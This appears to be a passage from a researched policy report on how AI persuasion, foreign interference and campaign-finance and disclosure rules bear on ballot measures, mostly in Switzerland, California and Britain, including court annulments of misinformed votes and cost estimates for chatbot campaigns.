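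On this evidence, the initiative would almost certainly have lost even without Russia's involvement. The interference may have lost the initiative a few votes and may also have won it some, but the polls are not precise enough to show which effect was larger.

### What it would take to measure an effect

A pollster could have tested the backfire theory fairly cheaply during the campaign by telling a random half of its respondents that the Russian foreign ministry supported the initiative, then asking everyone how they intended to vote. The difference between the two halves would be the effect of learning that fact. With 17,212 respondents, as in gfs.bern's August poll, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about two points. It would not measure the effect on people who had already heard about Russia's position, so June would have been a better time than September.

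The mailed-guide experiment in Oregon is a good model for testing ordinary advertising. A campaign could choose at random which Swiss municipalities see its online advertisements, then compare their official results with those of the other municipalities. The campaign would learn whether its money was well spent. The measured effect would be slightly too small, because some voters would see the advertisements while visiting another town or hear about them from friends there.

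Nobody should run an influence operation as an experiment, but platforms could study the ones they find. While investigating suspicious accounts, a platform could hide their posts from a random half of its Swiss users, and researchers could later ask people in both groups how they had voted. Even if everyone in the other group saw the posts, detecting an effect of half a percentage point on an evenly divided measure would take about 310,000 survey responses, far more than any Swiss poll collects. Researchers would need fewer people if the effect were larger or if they surveyed the same people before and after the campaign.

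When no such experiment is possible, researchers at least need to know how many different people saw a message, when they saw it, and whether the campaign or the platform's software selected them. They also need the posts and accounts that a platform has deleted, since otherwise the most suspicious material would be missing from the record. Regular interviews with the same voters, starting before the campaign, would show who changed their minds. If some of them volunteered a log of what appeared on their phones, researchers could check whether those who changed their minds had seen the messages.

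Part of this record already exists for traditional media. Since September 2018, the University of Zurich's monitor, described in *Abstimmungsmonitor* (Udris, 2026), has tracked the amount and tone of news coverage during the nine weeks of campaigning before each vote. If researchers also interviewed the people who received abuse, such data could help show whether the abuse drove opponents of the population cap out of public debate.

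American records also need to separate ballot measures from candidates, because both appear on the November ballot. A total for AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterm elections includes advertisements for candidates, so it can't serve as a figure for ballot measures. The nearly $1 billion that Californian ballot-measure campaigns spent that year is also too broad, since it covers campaigning with and without AI. An archive would have to record which measure each advertisement concerned, how the campaign had used AI, and how much the campaign had paid to show it. These records would still show only how much AI-made advertising voters could have seen. To find out whether AI made the advertisements more effective, a campaign would have to show an AI-made version and a conventional one to randomly chosen areas and compare the results.

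## Whether voting often raises or lowers the risk

A place that votes often gives persuaders more opportunities. Suppose an AI campaign can add one point to its side's share of the vote, so it can only change results where the losing side got more than 49%. If one measure in 25 is that close, a country that votes on a dozen measures a year, as Switzerland did in 2026, will have such a result about every two years, compared with every 250 years for a country that votes on one measure a decade. The one in 25 is an assumption, but at least three Swiss federal votes between 2008 and 2022 were this close.

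If voters don't decide a question, someone else must. Even in Switzerland, parliament alone settles most legislation, because citizens rarely challenge its acts. A fair assessment of the risk therefore compares a popular vote with the election or parliamentary vote that would otherwise have decided the matter, and takes into account whether frequent voting makes each popular vote easier or harder to sway.

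### Ballot measures and candidate elections

The best-supported reason to think ballot measures are more exposed to persuasion than elections is that they carry no party label. This is probably why television advertising had a much larger effect on ballot measures than on presidential elections in the border-county studies.

A party label alone isn't enough to protect voters from persuasion. Chatbots moved preferences about three times as far in Canada and Poland as in the United States, although the candidates in all three countries represented well-known parties. Labels probably protect best when voters also know the candidates well, as Americans knew Trump. Labels can't help voters choose in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or in nonpartisan local races.

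An election also puts far more at stake, because someone who sways a close parliamentary election may influence hundreds of later laws, while someone who sways a ballot measure usually changes one. Swiss courts help limit what a single vote can change by requiring each measure to deal with one subject. They annulled a cantonal vote in Appenzell Ausserrhoden in 2006 because the measure broke this rule, even though 59.6% of voters had accepted it. The rule offers limited protection because one decision often depends on another. In 2022 the Swiss voted on two halves of a pension reform, a tax rise and a higher retirement age for women, and a No to either would have defeated both.

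People are easier to sway on obscure questions than on familiar ones, and places that hold frequent votes put many obscure questions on the ballot. Parliaments also decide obscure questions, often in a clause of a long bill that the public never hears about, whereas a ballot measure has a title, an official explanation and a known date. But a few members of the relevant parliamentary committee may understand the clause well and notice a misleading argument. Most voters have no such specialist to rely on unless a party or interest group takes a position.

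### Tired voters

The evidence on long ballots comes mainly from San Diego County, where voters in different places reach the same question after different numbers of local contests. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) used these differences in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* and found that people who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain or to use a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or the first candidate listed. They estimate that without this "choice fatigue", abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in the data would have passed instead of failing.

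An earlier version, in Augenblick's doctoral thesis, *Essays in market design and behavioral economics* (2010), found that moving the average contest to the top of the ballot would lower the No share on propositions by 2.9 percentage points. That would have passed 22 of the 352 propositions. Fatigue may therefore matter about as much as the mailed guides did in Oregon.

Texas, by contrast, has drawn lots for the order of its ballot measures since 1986, and those near the top have done no better than those near the bottom. The two findings are compatible, because the San Diego study compared people who had voted in more or fewer candidate races before they reached the propositions, while the Texas lottery only changes the order of the propositions themselves. In both Texas and California, measures on longer ballots do get fewer Yes votes, by 0.3 to 0.4 points for each additional measure, but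 this may be because longer ballots contain more weak proposals.

Some voters vote against a measure out of fatigue, without being persuaded. Fatigue also makes relying on a single source of advice more attractive. A Californian facing 14 propositions might ask one AI assistant about all of them, and a consistent slant in its answers could affect all 14 decisions. A misleading campaign leaflet about one measure would affect only the vote on that measure.

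For a given number of measures, voting more often makes each ballot shorter. Switzerland decided about as many national measures in 2026 as California did state measures, but spread them over four dates. If choice fatigue is the concern, more frequent votes with fewer questions each time would be better. But some people may not bother to vote four times a year, and when turnout is low, a campaign needs to change fewer votes to affect the result.

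### Testing methods from one vote to the next

Campaigns can find out which arguments work without a real vote. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their persuasive models on conversations with paid survey participants, which a campaign could arrange at any time. That reduces the advantage of frequent votes, which let a persuader in Switzerland try out a method in a March vote and use an improved version in June, while a Californian campaign usually has to wait two years.

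Real votes are more useful for learning how to reach people, for example which invitations get them to open a chatbot. Reaching people was the hardest part of AI persuasion in the cost estimates, so repeated practice could help campaigns. A campaign learns little from the official result alone, because it can't tell whether an extra half a percentage point came from its chatbot or from something else. To learn more, it would have to choose at random which areas to contact, as the Oregon group did, and most campaigns don't like to leave out voters they could reach.

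Journalists and officials also learn from frequent votes. Swiss journalists had seen RT's articles under an invented name during the broadcasting campaign, six months before the neutrality vote in September 2026. In a country that votes once a decade, reporters and officials would have to start almost from scratch each time.

### AI that drafts initiatives and gathers signatures

Votes may become more frequent if AI makes it easier to start an initiative. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026), a political scientist who studies direct democracy, argues that it will, because AI lowers three barriers. Someone who wants a new law has needed lawyers to write a text that survives court review, and a language model can now draft one. AI can also identify likely supporters and direct volunteers to the right streets at the right times. It can also invent thousands of online supporters, so that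 a petition looks like a popular movement and attracts real ones.

In Altman's hypothetical scenario for 2029, an AI system financed by hidden backers drafts an initiative for mass deportations and organises the signatures in days. Fake personas overwhelm the opposition, and the measure passes with 58%. Altman regards citizens' initiatives as a "safety valve" that lets people express grievances before they turn into unrest, but only where civic groups are strong and the public can debate properly. Altman fears that AI will make such votes more frequent while weakening both conditions.

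The essay offers no data on how much faster or cheaper a petition becomes, and it overstates parts of its argument. It predicts that a message tailored to each voter will be "vastly more effective than any broadcast message", but personal data added less than half a point on average in the large British experiment. It also lists the 2016 Brexit vote among recent shocks with dynamics similar to AI-driven interference, though that vote took place years before today's language models.

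Cheaper drafting will matter most to small groups. The parties and interest organisations that launch many Swiss initiatives already have lawyers, and drafting a legal text costs little compared with a national campaign. Signatures are a bigger obstacle. Even the well-organised Swiss People's Party needed nine months to collect them for its initiative to cap the population, at more than 400 a day. Invented supporters can make a petition look popular but can't validly sign it. Better routes for volunteers might shorten the collection, but somebody still has to ask each person to sign.

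Electronic signatures would remove much of this obstacle. A chatbot could persuade someone and offer a link to sign in the same conversation, before the effect faded. The Swiss trials of electronic signatures, if they go ahead, could therefore increase the number of initiatives more than AI drafting does.

Voters would still have to approve the additional proposals, and the Swiss have accepted only about one initiative in nine. If AI doubled the number of initiatives from four a year to eight and the success rate stayed the same, about one a year would pass instead of one every two years. The success rate might well fall, since the additional initiatives would include many that nobody had previously thought worth the effort. The larger problem might be that each proposal would get less attention, because newspapers, parties and civic groups would have twice as many to examine with the same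 staff.

Altman also recommends a compulsory period of debate between the day an initiative qualifies and the vote. The time allowed for debate need not depend on how often a country votes. Switzerland in effect has such a period, since the vote on the population cap took place more than two years after its signatures were delivered. Governments, rather than citizens, called the hurried votes that the essay cites. Qatar's ruler announced a vote on abolishing legislative elections only a few weeks before it took place in November 2024, and 90.6% of voters approved.

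### Practice, familiar issues and party advice

People who vote several times a year may learn where to look for information and whose advice to trust. This is plausible, and the heavy use of the Swiss official booklet fits it, but voters may use the booklet partly because it arrives free in every letterbox. None of the AI persuasion experiments compared people who vote on laws often with people who rarely do. High-profile votes also bring in people who skipped earlier ones, so some voters in the biggest contests are likely to be among the least practised.

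Voters should be harder to influence on recurring issues because they have already heard the arguments. Immigration is the clearest Swiss example, but repetition helps less on technical subjects. Switzerland voted on the taxation of married couples in February 2016 and again in March 2026, after years of further debate, yet many voters still found the second question hard to understand and decided late. They had probably heard before that some couples pay more tax because they are married, but the remedy they had to judge was new.

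Party recommendations seem to protect voters more reliably. In the Swiss estimates, the loss of a large party's support took away far more votes than doubling the advertising could win back. Frequent voting probably strengthens this protection. Swiss parties have to take positions on national measures several times a year, so they have procedures for doing so and voters know where to find their recommendations. When a country votes only on rare and momentous questions, its parties may be internally divided, as they were over the measures LeDuc described as volatile, and voters then get less clear advice on the decisions where they most need it.

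### How long results last

If voters could easily reverse a mistake, a manipulated result would do less harm. The right to vote again exists almost everywhere, but people use it less than one might expect. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, summarises a study of more than 800 policies that American states put to a popular vote after 1900. All of them finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Measures that barely passed and measures that barely failed had almost the same public support, so any later difference in the law should come from the result itself. (Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.)

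A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. The failed policies did most of their catching up in the first years and decades, when supporters tried again. The gap was more than 40 points after both 20 and 40 years. A small persuasion effect can change the result of a vote this close, and on these figures the change would often still be in effect after everyone who took part had died.

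Freitas-Groff found no sign that people came to like a policy because it had passed. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that they stopped thinking about it. Policies that affected many people, or that had received a lot of news coverage before the campaign, were less likely to last, presumably because someone kept raising them. How long policies lasted differed little between states with different requirements for getting a measure onto the ballot, which is evidence against the idea that easy access to the ballot leads voters to correct their mistakes.

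Supporters of a defeated measure do sometimes try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study local votes on buying land for conservation. Municipalities where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than those where one narrowly passed, or roughly one extra attempt for every two narrow defeats.

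A mistaken Yes vote also appears to have longer-lasting effects than a mistaken No. Close to four in ten narrowly defeated policies were eventually in force anyway, while only about two in ten narrowly approved ones were later no longer in force. A persuader who gets a bad law passed therefore has a better chance of a lasting result than one who frightens voters out of a reform, which may only delay it. However, getting a bad law passed is harder.

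Laws made by legislatures also persist. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of American legislation and of referendums in other countries. But proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, since legislators can bargain over the details. Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a finished text.

### When a court annuls a vote

Voters who learn that the authorities misled them can sometimes get a court to annul the result. In April 2019, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled a federal vote for the first time since the modern Swiss state began in 1848, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Court has overturned federal vote for the time being* (2024). The vote, held in February 2016, was on taxing married couples, and the official booklet had badly undercounted the couples at a disadvantage. Many people had expected the initiative to pass,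 as Euronews (2019) noted, and it had won in most cantons. It failed by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152, so the result would have changed if about 27,500 people had voted Yes instead of No.

The government corrected its figure in June 2018, and a voter named Claude Béglé filed a complaint three days later. The court's ruling, *1C_338/2018* (2019), explains that judges can't review the official booklet itself, but can ask whether voters had enough accurate information from all sources combined to form an opinion. Such a complaint must rest on a fact that existed at the time of the vote but that nobody outside the administration could reasonably have known. Here the estimate used data from 2001, and officials knew that it was out of date.

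The judges then weighed how close the result was, how serious the error was, how it could have affected voters, and how much disruption an annulment would cause. The error had made the reform look expensive for the small group it would benefit, because the cost estimate already included the couples missing from the count. The government pointed to a survey in which No voters mainly objected to the initiative's definition of marriage as between a man and a woman. The court refused to rely on the survey, since nobody could know which argument had decided each person's vote. The court required only that the errors could have changed the result.

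The vote was never repeated because the committee behind the initiative withdrew it in 2020. The court allowed this, according to its press release *Initiative « Pour le couple et la famille »* (2020), because the government had not yet set a new date. Parliament later drafted a law to tax spouses separately in response to another initiative, according to Deloitte's *Switzerland abolishes marriage penalty in historic referendum*. Voters approved the law in March 2026, ten years after the misinformed vote and more than forty years after the court first found the old system unconstitutional in principle.

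The court has examined two other federal votes long after they were held and let both results stand. It described all three cases in *1C_487/2024* (2024).

| Federal vote | Result | Error in the official information | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tax reform, 2008 | 50.5% Yes | Tax losses turned out ten times as high as forecast | 2011: result stands |
| Taxation of married couples, 2016 | 50.8% No | 80,000 couples instead of about 454,000 | 2019: result annulled |
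| Pension reform, 2022 | 50.5% Yes | Funding need put at 18.5 billion francs over ten years; later models gave 10 to 20 billion | 2024: result stands |

The margins were similar in all three cases. The error in the pension case was smaller and concerned a forecast that nobody could yet check. The other important difference was that the company tax and pension reforms had passed and taken effect. By 2024, shops were charging a higher value-added tax, women were planning for a later retirement, and voters had accepted an additional pension payment with the new rules already in place. The 2019 annulment disrupted nothing because the initiative had been rejected and so had not changed the law.

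A Swiss court can correct a wrongful No much more easily than a wrongful Yes. American evidence on how long policies last also suggests that a wrongful Yes is harder to reverse. Whoever wins a Yes by deception benefits because supporters of the old law often lose interest and judges hesitate to undo a law that people have begun to rely on.

In all three cases the misleading information came from the government. It is harder to have a vote annulled over false claims by private campaigners, according to Lubishtani and Flattet (2019), in *La démocratie directe face à la manipulation de l'information par des particuliers*. Swiss law generally relies on voters to recognise exaggeration and on opponents to answer it. A court would annul a vote only if the false information appeared too late for anyone to rebut it or check it against a reliable source, and probably changed the result. Lubishtani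 and Flattet argue that hiding the sender's identity behind false accounts could also count as an unlawful influence. But they expect voters to be more careful with claims found only on social media than with those in established news outlets, which would make it harder to show that the social media claims had misled them.

A convincing deepfake released two days before a close vote might meet this test, though many people would already have voted by post. A persuasive chatbot probably wouldn't, because its arguments may be accurate but one-sided, and they are spread over thousands of private conversations that a complainant can't see.

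The court doesn't always need a very close result to annul a vote. In 1988 it annulled the Laufental district's 56.7% vote against joining the canton of Basel-Landschaft because the government of Bern, the canton Laufental would have left, had helped finance the campaign. Cases seem strongest when there is a single identifiable source and a document, such as a payment record or a booklet, that proves what happened.

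### What a lobbyist could do with AI

A lobbyist has far fewer people to persuade in a legislature than in a popular vote. When the Swiss parliament decided what to recommend on the population cap, 29 members of the lower chamber and 11 of the upper could have reversed the decision by switching sides. Reversing the popular vote would have taken about 158,000 people.

For the same reason, AI persuasion adds less in a parliament. A chatbot's main advantage is that it can hold long conversations with very many people at almost no cost. An industry that cares about a law can already afford to send a skilled person to talk with 40 legislators, several times if necessary, who can also offer them lasting political support. Legislators also vote on related questions for years, often have expert colleagues and hear from opposing lobbyists. The persuasion experiments tested ordinary members of the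 public, so it is unknown how much a chatbot would influence a legislator.

AI could help a lobbyist more by reading every bill and amendment, finding the clause that matters to a client and drafting a replacement that a busy legislator could introduce unchanged. Altman's point about legal drafting applies at least as well here, because an amendment needs no signatures. Small companies could also afford this monitoring, which until now has favoured large ones.

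AI can also fake public opinion. A legislator who receives 2,000 different, well-written letters can't easily tell whether 2,000 constituents wrote them. Popular votes have an advantage here because false personas can't vote. They may still influence a ballot measure by making an opinion look common, but the count shows what voters chose. A parliament that judges public opinion from letters and online comments has no comparable check.

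Misled voters can also challenge a result in court, which people governed by a misled parliament may be unable to do. In Switzerland, citizens generally can't challenge acts of the federal parliament before the Federal Supreme Court, so a complaint like Béglé's about the information given to legislators would normally fail. They can, however, force a popular vote on the law by petition. A lobbyist who wants a controversial law therefore has to persuade parliament and then the voters. In California, an initiative needs only the voters' approval, because the legislature can't block it.

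### Which votes are most exposed

The ranking below compares types of vote by how much AI persuasion could raise the chance of a changed result, not by how much damage that change would do. No study has compared all these types, so the order is a judgement, and adjacent types could easily swap places.

| Place | Type of vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most exposed) | Local measure on an unfamiliar question | Few voters, little news coverage, and often no party advice or organised opposition |
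| 2 | Little-known initiative on a long state ballot | No party label or official recommendation, tired voters, and no need to win in the legislature first |
| 3 | Referendum on a technical law | Many voters decide late, but parliament has examined the text and the parties give advice |
| 4 | Rare national referendum on a new question | Opinions are unsettled and parties may be divided, but both sides campaign heavily and journalists pay close attention |
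| 5 | National initiative on a familiar issue | Most voters have made up their minds, and both sides are well organised |
| 6 | National election | Candidates have party labels and are usually well known |
| 7 (least exposed) | Vote in parliament | Lobbyists can already afford to talk with every member, so cheap conversations add little |

Frequent voting affects the top and the middle of this table differently. It gives parties and journalists practice with national questions, which should help most with the technical laws in third place. It does little for a town voting on a zoning rule that no party has noticed. Holding more votes there mainly means that more of them take place without parties or journalists watching.

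Rare national referendums rank only fourth, but a mistake in one could do the most harm. They may settle a constitution or a country's membership of an international union, and people soon start to rely on the result. Countries also get little practice at them, because many of the journalists, officials and campaigners who handled one will have moved on by the next.

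## Rules on campaign money, sponsors and foreign involvement

Most rules on ballot-measure campaigns take effect when somebody spends or donates money. This made sense when campaigns had to pay for every advertisement and leaflet, because their spending roughly indicated how many voters they could reach. But chatbots are so cheap to run that a campaign that gets voters' attention for free could reach many of them while spending too little for the rules to apply.

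### Disclosure in Switzerland

Until recently, Swiss campaigns could keep their finances secret. The first national votes with compulsory disclosure took place in March 2024. Under the *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights*, as printed by droit-bilingue.ch, anyone who spends more than 50,000 francs on a campaign for a federal vote must disclose the campaign's income and identify each donor who gave more than 15,000 francs, including gifts in kind, in the 12 months before the vote. The budget is due 45 days before the vote and the final account 60 days after it. The Swiss Federal Audit Office publishes the budgets at least 30 days before the vote, at about the time voters receive their ballots.

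By 15 May 2026, campaigners had declared 15.52 million francs for the vote on the population cap, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Transparency in political funding* (2026). This was the highest total since disclosure began. Supporters of the cap had budgeted 6.4 million francs and opponents just over 9 million, as Faravel (2026) reported in *L'initiative des 10 millions de l'UDC a fait péter le budget*.

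The table compares this with other 2026 measures. The figures for the autumn votes come from La Télé's *Près de huit millions pour les campagnes de votation du 27 septembre* (2026) and *Votations du 29 novembre* (2026).

| Measure (2026) | Declared about a month before the vote |
|---|---|
| Population cap (June) | 15.52 million francs |
| Cut in the broadcasting fee (March) | 5.77 million |
| Neutrality initiative (September) | 5.51 million |
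| Arms exports (November) | 3.6 million |
| Food security initiative (September) | 2.35 million |
| Rise in value-added tax (November) | 1.7 million |
| Fireworks ban (November) | 0.98 million |
| Civilian service law (June) | 0.62 million |
| Taxation of married couples (November) | 0.3 million |
| Right to cash (March) | No campaign reported |

The civilian service law had the closer result of the two June votes but attracted only 4% of the declared money. Nobody reported a campaign on the right to cash, although so many voters decided late on it. The register cannot show whether there was little campaigning or whether several groups each spent less than 50,000 francs.

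Campaigners are responsible for the accuracy of their own figures, and the budgets that voters see tend to be too low. Final income for the March 2026 votes was 10.71 million francs, 22% more than the budgets published beforehand, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office. For the November 2025 votes, income exceeded the budgets by 15%. The totals can also include some money twice, because when one organisation passes funds to another, both report them.

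The Audit Office checks only a sample of campaigns, often after the vote. According to its *Liste der materiell geprüften politischen Akteurinnen und Akteure*, the SGV, an association, submitted its budget of 170,000 francs for a November 2025 vote only after voting day, although it had approved the money in April. *Abschluss der Kontrolle nach Artikel 12 der Verordnung über die Transparenz* (2025) describes the office's check of a small party's campaign on electronic identity cards, which started two months after the vote. The maximum fine for deliberately breaking the disclosure rules is 40,000 francs, less than a campaign may spend without reporting anything.

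Donors can also give through an intermediary. If the intermediary is listed as the donor, the public may not learn who originally paid. Lobbywatch's *UBS bestaft die FDP* (2026) reports that 1.38 million francs reached Swiss parties through supporters' associations in 2025.

The Audit Office does not think it is the right body to carry out these checks, according to La Télé's *Recettes des partis politiques en baisse en 2025, selon le CDF* (2026). Swissinfo reports that the justice ministry is reviewing the rules. Outsiders can now examine the checks more closely, because the Federal Administrative Court ruled in May 2026 that freedom-of-information law also applies to political-finance documents (press release *Dokumente zur Politikfinanzierung fallen unter das Öffentlichkeitsprinzip*, 2026), and the Audit Office published more about its checks in July.

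California requires disclosure from much smaller campaigns. A group that raises $2,000 in a year must register as a committee. In the 90 days before an election, committees must report each contribution of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Their advertisements must also name their three largest donors of $50,000 or more, whereas under Swiss federal rules voters have to look up this information in a register.

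### Why American courts reject limits

Switzerland does not limit how much eligible donors can give. Neither does California for ballot measures, because the US Supreme Court has left states little room to set limits.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed limits on contributions to candidates, because a politician might repay a large donor with favours. Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, it struck down by five votes to four a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money on most ballot measures. Two banks and three other companies had challenged the law because they wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the risk of corruption "simply is not present in a popular vote on a public issue", since there is no candidate who could repay a donor.

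Berkeley, California, tried a milder rule, capping contributions to ballot-measure committees at $250. A group opposing rent control accepted nine larger contributions, totalling $20,850, and challenged the cap. In *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981), the Supreme Court struck it down by eight votes to one. The majority noted that the city already had another safeguard, a requirement that committees reveal their donors.

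These rulings treat corruption as the main danger, but people who favour limits usually worry more that one side will drown out the other. In *Bellotti*, the court did not entirely dismiss this concern, but it found no evidence that companies had overwhelmed Massachusetts voters. Later findings that advertising can move a result by a few points are better evidence than the court had in 1978, but they fall well short of showing that money overwhelms voters, who regularly reject measures whose supporters have far more money than their opponents.

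The argument about corruption is also weaker when an elected politician sponsors a measure and raises money for it, because donors may expect some gratitude from the politician.

Even limits on ordinary campaign contributions can fail in court. *Alaska Caps Campaign Cash* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that Alaskans voted overwhelmingly for new limits in August 2026, five years after a federal court struck down similar limits. In November they faced a separate vote on whether to repeal rules requiring disclosure of the sources of political spending.

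### Spending limits in Britain

Britain limits spending in referendums under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000. In the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, the lead campaign on each side could spend up to £7 million during the ten weeks before the vote. Political parties' limits depended on their previous election results, and other registered campaigners could each spend up to £700,000. Anyone who wanted to spend more than £10,000 had to register. The two lead campaigns also received public money, free mailings and broadcasts, which helped the side with less money.

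The limits applied to each campaigner rather than to each side. Campaigners for remaining in the EU reported spending about £19 million, and campaigners for leaving reported about £13 million. That ratio of about three to two is much more even than the roughly eleven to one in California's vote on Uber and Lyft drivers, though the two votes differed in many other ways.

Such limits encourage campaigners to divide their spending among friendly groups. In July 2018 the Electoral Commission, which enforces the rules, found that Vote Leave had exceeded its limit by almost £450,000. Vote Leave had worked with a smaller group, BeLeave, on £675,000 of spending that it should have counted as its own. The commission fined Vote Leave £61,000 two years after the referendum, and the result stood.

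Late reporting makes it hard to catch such breaches in time. The large referendum campaigns had six months after the vote to submit their accounts. The Electoral Reform Society's *ERS Briefing on Political Finance* (2026) describes a similar delay in British elections, where the public learns about donations weekly during the final campaign but about spending only months later.

### What a contribution cap might change

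Nobody has yet established whether caps would have changed American ballot-measure results. Aspuru and Navarro planned to simulate this for the 50 heavily advertised measures in their study, but their 2023 draft contains the design of the simulation and no results.

The researchers' existing estimates are not enough because a cap on one side's donations also changes what the other side does. A company that expects a weak opponent may spend less than it is allowed to, and its opponents may raise more once they think they can win. Their planned model therefore treats the two campaigns as competitors that respond to each other.

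In the draft's border counties, a lead of 1,000 television advertisements was associated with about one point more in the margin between Yes and No. At that rate, if one side airs 8,000 advertisements and the other 2,000, the richer side gains roughly three points in its share of the vote. Capping each side at 4,000 would reduce this to about one point. This calculation assumes that every advertisement has the same effect and that the richer side does not spend the money it saves on mailings or a chatbot.

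A cap on each donor's contributions would work differently from a cap on each campaign's spending. It would hardly affect a committee with 50,000 small donors but would severely restrict one that relied on three companies, so business-funded campaigns would lose the most.

Aspuru and Navarro attribute unlimited spending on ballot measures to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, but that case was about candidate elections. Companies were already free to spend on ballot measures under the earlier *Bellotti* decision. A state could introduce the caps used in the planned simulation only if the court abandoned precedents more than 40 years old.

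### Foreign money

American federal law bans foreign nationals from contributing or spending money in connection with a federal, state or local election. In 2021 the Federal Election Commission decided that a vote on a ballot measure does not count as an election under this law. The case concerned a mining company with an Australian parent that had helped fund opposition to a 2018 Montana initiative on mining permits. Members of Congress have introduced bills to close this gap, but in the meantime states have passed their own bans.

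California has banned foreign spending on ballot-measure campaigns since the 1990s. Maine's voters approved a ban in 2023, with 86% in favour, after a company owned by the Canadian province of Quebec had spent more than $20 million on a campaign over a power line. Ohio followed in 2024, and Kansas, Kentucky and Missouri in 2025.

Courts have disagreed about how far such bans may go. Maine's law also covered American companies in which a foreign government owned at least 5%. A federal appeals court kept it blocked in 2025, largely because it would silence companies that were almost entirely American-owned. Ohio's ban applied to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. A trial judge blocked that part, but an appeals court let the state enforce it while the case continued.

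Article 76h of Switzerland's Federal Act on Political Rights bans anonymous campaign donations and donations from abroad, except those from Swiss citizens living abroad. The ban binds only parties and campaigns that have to disclose their finances. A campaign that spends 40,000 francs on a federal vote is exempt from disclosure, so it can take all of that money from a foreign donor. As worded, the article also covers only the acceptance of donations, so it does not stop a foreign group from spending its own money to address Swiss voters.

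Russia's involvement in the neutrality vote included an embassy statement, a Telegram post and articles on a Russian state broadcaster's website. None of these involved a donation to a Swiss committee, so they would have been just as lawful under a ban on all foreign money in Swiss campaign accounts.

### Sponsor labels in the European Union

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025 and covers referendums at national, regional and local level. Each political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political advertising, names the sponsor and the vote it concerns, and states whether the sponsor used targeting. A linked notice must give details such as the amount paid and the source of the money.

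The regulation also restricts online targeting. Advertisers may use personal data only if they collected it directly from the person, with explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. In the three months before a vote, companies may not sell political advertising to sponsors based in or controlled from countries outside the EU.

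Google and Meta had both stopped selling political advertisements in the EU by early October 2025 because they considered the new duties too difficult to apply and legally uncertain. These platforms therefore no longer carry political advertisements there, even well-labelled ones.

Chen and colleagues found people to talk with their chatbot partly through advertisements on Meta's platforms. A campaign in the EU can no longer do this because Meta has withdrawn political advertising there. Attention is the scarcest resource for such a campaign, so the withdrawal may have made AI persuasion harder. But it has also hurt small, open campaigns that relied on cheap online advertisements. Politicians with millions of followers and foreign groups with fake accounts do not need these advertisements.

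Switzerland is outside the EU, so the regulation does not cover its votes.

### Does disclosure change votes?

Disclosure can change votes only if voters learn something new from it. Lupia's exit poll on the 1988 insurance measures suggests that they sometimes do, but the poll could not prove that knowing the insurers' position changed anyone's vote.

Experiments have given mixed answers on whether revealing who paid for an attack advertisement weakens it, but two studies found that it can. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement by an outside group. Those who were told about the financial interests behind it tended to discount it. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, found that attacks by an unknown group worked better than the same attacks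 by a candidate, and that revealing the group's donors removed this advantage.

Both experiments were about candidates. David Primo's *Information at the Margin* (2013) is about a ballot measure and is less encouraging. Primo let participants read material such as newspaper articles and a voter guide, with or without information on who had funded the campaigns. The funding information hardly helped them identify where interest groups stood, because the other material had already made this fairly clear. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes many disclosure rules, published an earlier version of the study, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, disclosure should matter more on measures that newspapers ignore.

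Some real campaigns look like successes for disclosure. In June 2010 the utility company PG&E spent about $46 million supporting California's Proposition 16, which would have made it harder for local governments to compete with the company. Opponents had barely $100,000. The advertisements had to name PG&E as the main funder, and the measure lost with about 47% of the vote. We can't tell how many votes the disclosure changed, since voters had other reasons to reject the proposal and also heard about the company's role from newspapers.

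A version of Oregon's mailed-guide experiment could measure how much donors' names affect votes. The group mailing the guides would print its main donors' names on those for a random half of the precincts, and researchers would compare the official results from the two halves.

Disclosure may also discourage a company from funding a campaign that would embarrass it, an effect that experiments on voters cannot measure.

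### A committee with a chatbot

Suppose a Swiss committee wants voters to reject a federal law and spends 50,000 francs (roughly $60,000), the disclosure threshold, on a persuasive chatbot. If it finds users through online advertisements at the prices Chen and colleagues paid, that would buy 16,000 to 23,000 conversations. At 20 conversations per lasting supporter, the committee would gain about 800 to 1,100 supporters, or around 0.03% of the votes cast on the civilian service law. To change a national result this way, it would have to spend far more than the threshold, and so disclose its income and large donors.

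The calculation changes if the committee gets attention for free, for example because a popular podcast recommends the chatbot or a large association sends the link to its members. At five cents per conversation, $60,000 pays for 1.2 million conversations. On the same assumptions, these would produce 60,000 lasting supporters, or 1.8% of the votes cast. This is an upper limit, because it is very unlikely that more than a third of Swiss voters would open a committee's chatbot. But at the turnout of June 2026, fewer than 20,000 supporters would be enough to reverse a result as close as the 50.5% for the 2022 pension reform.

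Local votes are easier to swing. In a small town, the conversations needed to reverse a fairly close result would cost much less than 50,000 francs, even if the committee had to advertise. The federal disclosure rules don't cover local votes, though some cantons have their own rules.

Britain's spending limit would similarly become much less effective if campaigns could reach voters without paying for advertising. The limit for a lead campaign in 2016 was £7 million, or roughly $9 million. That would pay for about three million chatbot conversations if the campaign found voters through advertising, and about 180 million, or almost four for every registered voter, if it reached them for free. The limit would then no longer restrain chatbot use, though it would still restrain television and poster campaigns.

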